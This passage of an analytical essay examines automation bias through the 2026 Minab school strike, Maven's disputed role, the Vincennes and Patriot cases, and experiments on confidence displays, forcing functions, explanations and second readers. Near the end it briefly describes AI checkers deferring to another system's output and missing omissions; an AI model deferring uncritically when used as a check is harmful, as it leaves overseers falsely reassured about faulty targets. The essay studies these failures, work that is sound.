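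The people who reviewed the target could have checked it by comparing old and new satellite images or by searching the internet, where the school appeared even in business listings. American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did this here. Warnings to verify old records again were reportedly disregarded.

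It is also uncertain how long the reviewers had. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That rate does not show how much time anyone spent on the school, because many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared most fixed targets long before the war. The note about the changes had already existed for about seven years.

Public accounts give two interpretations of AI's role. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's September 2026 account, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They listed faulty intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI as causes. Some staff at Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and apparently assumed that the intelligence was sound when it flagged nothing. The officials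 also blamed the rushed timetable and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that other people are responsible for the data in the system and for spotting faulty intelligence. It added that there is no evidence its software caused the mistaken strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) supports part of this defence. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human analysts had missed the changes in the images or failed to update the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake because it can compare far more images and public records than people can.

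These readings conflict less than they seem to. Palantir's denial is about what its software was meant to do, while Bloomberg's account is about what users believed it would do. If Maven was never designed to detect outdated records, then staff who took the lack of a warning to mean the records were current made an omission error, even though the software worked as designed. Human analysts could have created the false record, and other staff could then have missed it because they trusted Maven.

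Whether anyone would have checked the record more carefully without Maven remains in dispute. The failure clearly could not have happened without the outdated record, but such records were common before the system existed. According to The Decoder, American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. On the public evidence, reliance on AI may have removed a chance to catch the error but did not create it.

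There is no public evidence that AI chose the school as a target. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not establish that the school was one of them. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades.

Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation and spoke six months after Albergotti's. But both accounts rely on unnamed people, and officials may prefer to blame software, while a software company may prefer to blame its customer's data. The Pentagon's report could help settle the matter, but as of early December 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. In October, The Straits Times reported that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but that senior officials planned to hold it back until after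 the November elections at the earliest. A separate intelligence review was also delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

### Mechanisms and rates

A well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible and show how it happens. The Vincennes tapes prove that a crew can report that an aircraft is descending while their own consoles show it climbing. They also rule out a faulty radar as the cause, which interviews alone could not have done. Engineers can then check other systems for the same weakness, such as a device that keeps monitoring an airfield after the aircraft it was tracking has left.

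A case report says much less about how often such failures occur. The Patriot shootdowns are unusual because the Defense Science Board published figures for the system's ordinary work. Even so, the result depends on what one counts:

| What the two shootdowns are compared with | Share |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements (9 missiles and 2 friendly aircraft) | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
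| About 2.5 million possible encounters between a sortie and a battery | 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row assumes that every sortie came within view of all 60 or so batteries, so the true number of encounters was lower. The first row assumes that the batteries made no other mistaken engagements. Someone deciding whether to believe a missile warning needs a figure like the one in the first row, while a pilot assessing the risk of flying near the batteries needs one like that in the second. Two events are too few for a precise estimate. If shootdowns occur independently, the data fit any rate from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700.

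The same system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. A report on the shootdowns alone would omit this, and a commander who read only that report might switch off automation that prevents more deaths than it causes.

These cases are a biased sample because they became public through serious consequences or leaks. If the safety staff in Baltimore County had reached the principal in time, nobody outside the school would have heard about the crisp packet. Threats that no sensor detects are especially likely to go unrecorded. On 1 March 2026 an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, and the Army produced a report of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. If the drone had fallen into the sea, the Army probably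 would not have written a report.

News coverage is also selective. Journalists and their readers are interested in AI, so an error that involves a chatbot is more likely to be reported than the same error in a spreadsheet. A collection of news reports could therefore make AI seem responsible for a growing share of mistakes even if that share were constant. Secrecy has the opposite effect, since armed forces can classify their worst failures.

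**Hindsight.** People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The 2019 note on Minab looks like a clearer warning now than it would have before the strike. Suppose 500 targets in a database each have an unconnected note about some change, and ten of those targets have become schools or clinics. Before any strike, a given note would have only a 2% chance of pointing to one of the ten, so reviewers could reasonably have expected most notes to be unimportant. They should still have checked them, because a check takes perhaps an hour and a mistaken strike can kill a hundred children.

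Investigators know what to look for, and in a large organisation they will usually find someone who had the right information. To learn whether ignored warnings cause accidents, they would have to count how often people ignore similar warnings without an accident.

Hindsight can also hide the reasons people had for a wrong belief. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so the crew had some reason to expect that an aircraft worth challenging was military. But more than 1,700 commercial flights a week crossed the area, and ships challenge the aircraft that already look suspicious. The figures therefore do not show how likely it was that any one departure from Bandar Abbas was a fighter.

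To estimate rates, organisations would have to record ordinary days as carefully as accidents. Baltimore County, for example, would need to count the alerts its cameras produce, the alerts staff cancel, and the times someone calls the police after a cancellation. It would also need to know how many guns the cameras miss, which it could not learn from a log of alerts.

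## Trials of ways to reduce misplaced reliance

Investigators usually recommend safeguards after an accident. To test a safeguard, researchers give it to some people and not others, then count how often each group follows wrong advice. They also have to count how often each group rejects correct advice.

### Changes to the report

An aid can display how likely its advice is to be right, so that people know which advice to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested two such warnings together in a trial of 72 physicians, who received recommendations with errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the ratings by averaging results from three families of language models. Physicians with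 the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial with ChatGPT-4o, planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the warnings may have offset about half of that loss.

The warnings might help less with ordinary mistakes than with errors inserted by a researcher. Three models that can diagnose a case correctly can easily spot an inserted error, but they may all make the same mistake on a hard case. The result also combines sound and faulty recommendations, so it does not show how much good advice the physicians rejected.

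Confidence figures can influence people even when they don't predict whether the AI is right. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. They used 62.6% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. The researchers had chosen claims on which the AI was wrong equally often at both levels, so paying attention to the figure could not improve anyone's decisions. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers made the opposite mistake and followed their software equally often at high and low confidence, although its confidence did predict whether it was right.

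A graded alarm has several levels, which indicate how likely an alert is to be true. Psychologists have tested such alarms in laboratories since the 1980s. Suppose the scanner at the base gate, whose alerts are true only 1.9% of the time, divided its 5,090 alerts into 560 strong ones, 60 of them true, and 4,530 weak ones, 35 of them true. A strong alert would have a 10.7% chance of being true, enough to justify a search, while a weak one would have a 0.8% chance. The officer would find 60 armed vehicles that a single-level alarm would not justify searching, but would also search 500 unarmed ones. Officers might also start to treat a weak alert as an all-clear, even though a vehicle that causes one is almost 150 times as likely to carry a weapon as one that causes no alert.

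The wording of advice also affects how much people rely on it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 954 people, including 438 clinicians, read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without AI, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. They chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do, but not when the same AI only flagged a risk of violence. Flags may also have less influence than recommendations when the AI is right, which would be a drawback if the AI were usually right.

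### Links, dates and shared sources

Linking each claim to its source should make checking quicker. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants saw the AI's verdict on each claim with a certainty figure, could open two source documents beside it, and had up to five minutes per claim. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read no explanation.

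| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Participants who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no statistically significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, whether those were right or wrong. People who read explanations opened fewer documents, perhaps because the explanation seemed to be enough. All three groups could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. It does show that many people accept wrong verdicts even when the evidence is one click away and they have minutes to read it.

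Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Placing the source in the same window probably helped, but participants also had only two documents per claim and were taking part in a study about checking claims. An officer with links to 6,000 records has much less reason to open them all.

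Links may also reassure people who never open them. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which people over-relied less on AI answers that listed sources, although they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had checked that those sources were correct. Irrelevant sources under a wrong answer could increase over-reliance.

Links from a summary to its sources do not reveal omissions, because omitted information has no link. Software could help doctors find omissions by displaying the original record and highlighting the passages that the summary covers, so that they could skim the rest. Skimming could still take a long time if the record is long.

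A visible date warns readers that a record may be stale, provided it is the date when someone observed the fact. Designers could also make records expire, so that nobody could use them until someone rechecked them. If a database held 10,000 targets, each expired after two years and a recheck took an hour, staff would spend 5,000 hours a year on rechecking, or roughly three full-time jobs. This estimate may be too low. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that American staff who began updating several thousand North Korean targets in 2017 needed more than a year to update the critical ones.

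Expiry dates work only if reviewers actually recheck the information before renewing it. After an analyst noted changes at the Minab school in 2019, others reviewed the building several more times without updating the target database, according to the same article. A reviewer who only had to renew an expiry date could have renewed it without looking at a new image.

A summary could also mark claims that come from the same source. This might help because psychologists have found that people often give several accounts based on one source nearly as much weight as independent accounts. A trial could test the marks with the gate example. Officers who see that the shift summary repeats the scanner's alert should put the chance of a weapon near 2%, while those who take the summary as a second observation may put it near 27%. There seems to be no published trial of shared-source marks or expiry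 dates in AI briefings for people who make urgent decisions.

### Judging first and forced pauses

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are measures meant to stop people from accepting an AI's advice too quickly. The 199 participants had to answer before they saw the advice, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Staff on a busy ward might therefore switch them off.

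Vasconcelos and colleagues report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that the measures also made people follow right advice less often. This drawback grows as the aid improves. An aid that is right 95% of the time gives 19 pieces of right advice for every wrong one. If both kinds of error do equal harm, making people one percentage point more likely to reject right advice would cancel out a 19-point fall in over-reliance. Forced pauses therefore suit unreliable aids, or decisions such as air strikes, in which following wrong advice is much worse than rejecting right advice.

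Later experiments mostly support having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people in Spain used an AI that gave wrong assessments to help them judge whether defendants were guilty. They were less accurate when they saw the assessment before making their own judgement. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, both groups also did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

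But forcing measures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They were least effective among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Reordering the case information may not help either. In *Bias is persistent*, 308 lay people used a standard scale to assess the risk of reoffending. Irrelevant details influenced their assessments even when the information was ordered by how well it predicts reoffending.

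Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice still has some benefit under a deadline. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with imaginary alien patients, players with a clock on the screen over-relied on the AI less if they answered first. But they were slower, and at their pace would treat about 22 patients in 20 minutes instead of 29. A fixed pause is harder to justify in an emergency, because it takes the same time however urgent the case is. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute in total.

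People can make their own judgment before seeing the AI's output only if they have something else to base it on. A radiologist has the X-ray, but an officer cannot read 6,000 records before opening the summary, though they could read ten chosen at random. In the experiment with Amazon products, a summary had less influence on people who had already read some reviews, but nobody seems to have tested this with officers or doctors.

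### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Explanations should reduce over-reliance if they make an answer easier to check. For example, finding the way out of a maze can take minutes, but anyone can trace a line an AI has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. Across five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

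*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports similar results from two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some received a full explanation of the AI's suggestion, some a partial one meant to make them think, and some none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations, which let people see the AI's mistakes in tasks like these, reduced it more.

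Misplaced reliance depends on how much effort it takes to correct an error, as well as to find it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A hospital that makes doctors fill in a form whenever they override an alert may therefore increase over-reliance, even if it introduced the form to encourage careful thought.

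An explanation that people cannot check may simply persuade them. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, lay people had to tell a harmless mole from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also read an explanation by a language model, GPT-4V. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | With GPT-4V's explanation |
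|---|---|---|
| AI right (10 of 12 images) | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong (2 of 12 images) | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +7.7 |

When the AI was wrong, the explanations did the most harm, but they still produced the better average accuracy because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanations would lead to lower average accuracy than the prediction alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, so a clinic that cares more about missed cancers would need the two error rates separately.

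GPT-4V's explanations rarely described features that were absent from the image. More often, they described moles as meeting vague criteria, such as an irregular shape, that the moles met only partly. Most lay people, unlike a dermatologist, could not dispute that judgement. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how often a language model was right.

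Wrong advice with an explanation did not lower the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. Better evidence that experience helps is that medical students deferred more to wrong advice on the same task. The physicians also deferred, particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

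### Training and drills

Letting people experience an aid's failure may reduce misplaced reliance more than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who used a decision aid to supervise a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following wrong advice. The extra checking takes time, and the size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

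The evidence on training people to use language models is weaker. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with no untrained comparison group. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of following a misleading estimate were about a tenth as high among the more advanced residents. If the beginners had followed such estimates half the time, the advanced residents would have followed them about 8% of the time. But the groups differed in radiology training, so the simulation didn't test the effect of training about AI. The same problem limits the evidence from the West Point cadets' low error rate.

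A trial could give half of a hospital's doctors a general course on AI and the other half the same number of hours of practice with real summaries that contain typical faults, including omissions. The researchers would test both groups on sound and faulty summaries several months later to see which training does more to reduce misplaced reliance in the long term.

Planted-fault drills could regularly provide such experience, and they also measure reliance. Hunter and colleagues proposed them for AI but reported no results. Airports have long used a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they caught them. Drills on AI summaries would take staff time and could make people reject sound summaries more often, so a trial would have to measure both effects.

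### Second readers

A second reader can catch errors that the first one missed, but how many depends on what the second reader sees. Suppose 100 summaries each contain one serious fault. A careful reader could spot 60 of these faults from the text alone, for example because two dates conflict. The other 40 are omissions that leave no sign in the text. The first reader catches half of the visible faults, or 30, leaving 70 faults undetected.

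If a second reader sees only the same summaries and catches half of the remaining visible faults, 55 faults are left. A third reader would reduce this to 47 or 48, and adding more readers could never reduce it below 40. If the second reader instead checks the original records and catches half of all the remaining faults, 35 are left. That takes much longer, but an organisation could do it for a random sample of decisions or for the most dangerous ones.

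Even this example overstates how much a second reader of the same summary helps, because it assumes that the two readers miss different faults. In practice, a fault that one doctor overlooks is often hard for another to see. The second reader may also check less carefully knowing that a colleague has approved the summary, and the first may do the same knowing that someone else will check it. Breast-screening programmes that use two radiologists can partly avoid this problem by having each read the images without seeing the other's opinion. Both still see the same images, so neither can find a cancer that the X-ray does not show.

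### Vetting rules and limits on cases

Organisations can make checks compulsory. Target vetting, which is optional in American procedure, includes a review of new images and of any disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be "unthinkable". If so, requiring it would add little work before a planned campaign, and would remove the option of skipping it when time runs short.

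Another check had become routine but was not compulsory. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme, launched in 2022, called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) adds that Central Command's civilian-protection team shrank from ten people to one and that nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. This is informed opinion, not a measured effect, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error at Minab.

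Staffing also limits what a review rule can achieve. If each review takes an hour, ten people can review 80 sites in an eight-hour day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A limit on cases per reviewer would force commanders to start reviews earlier, add reviewers or strike fewer targets. Without a limit, reviewers can end up signing off on targets without checking them. But the delay a limit causes can also kill people if a real threat goes unanswered. There seems to be no published trial of case limits for people who review AI output, though a command exercise could test them by giving some teams twice as many targets as others.

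### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System after the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the software had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot tell how well it works without knowing how many errors it missed and how many correct records it flagged.

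Low cost and broad coverage are strong arguments for such checks. Software can compare every target with current maps, business listings and satellite images, and repeat the comparison on the day of the strike. Even a simple comparison might have flagged an error like the one at Minab for an analyst, who could have checked it in minutes.

The main objection to checking software is that it may use the same faulty data as the system it checks. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are mislabeled. A checker that searches independent sources flags seven of them, along with 20 correctly labeled ones. Three of the 973 unflagged targets are mislabeled, or 0.3%. A checker that uses only the target database flags the two mislabeled targets whose records are inconsistent, along with 20 correctly labeled ones. Eight of the 978 unflagged targets are mislabeled, or 0.8%, only slightly below the 1% before the check.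 Analysts who see no warning may feel equally reassured in both cases.

Using a different AI model does not solve this problem if both models read the same record. An AI checker may also defer to the first system's output, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines this risk in language models that use another analysis tool to look for security flaws in software. It tests remedies borrowed from research on people, such as making the model commit to a judgement before it sees the tool's result. AI checkers can also miss omissions, since Fox and colleagues found that AI models were much worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones.

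Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. If an analyst removes a school from one strike list after a warning but nobody corrects the database, the wrong label remains for the next planner. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

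No public trial shows whether Central Command's changes reduce errors. Central Command could run such a trial without risking lives. It could plant outdated labels in a copy of the target database and count how many of them Maven flags. It could then give the unflagged targets to two groups of analysts, tell only one group that Maven had checked them, and see which group finds more of the remaining errors.
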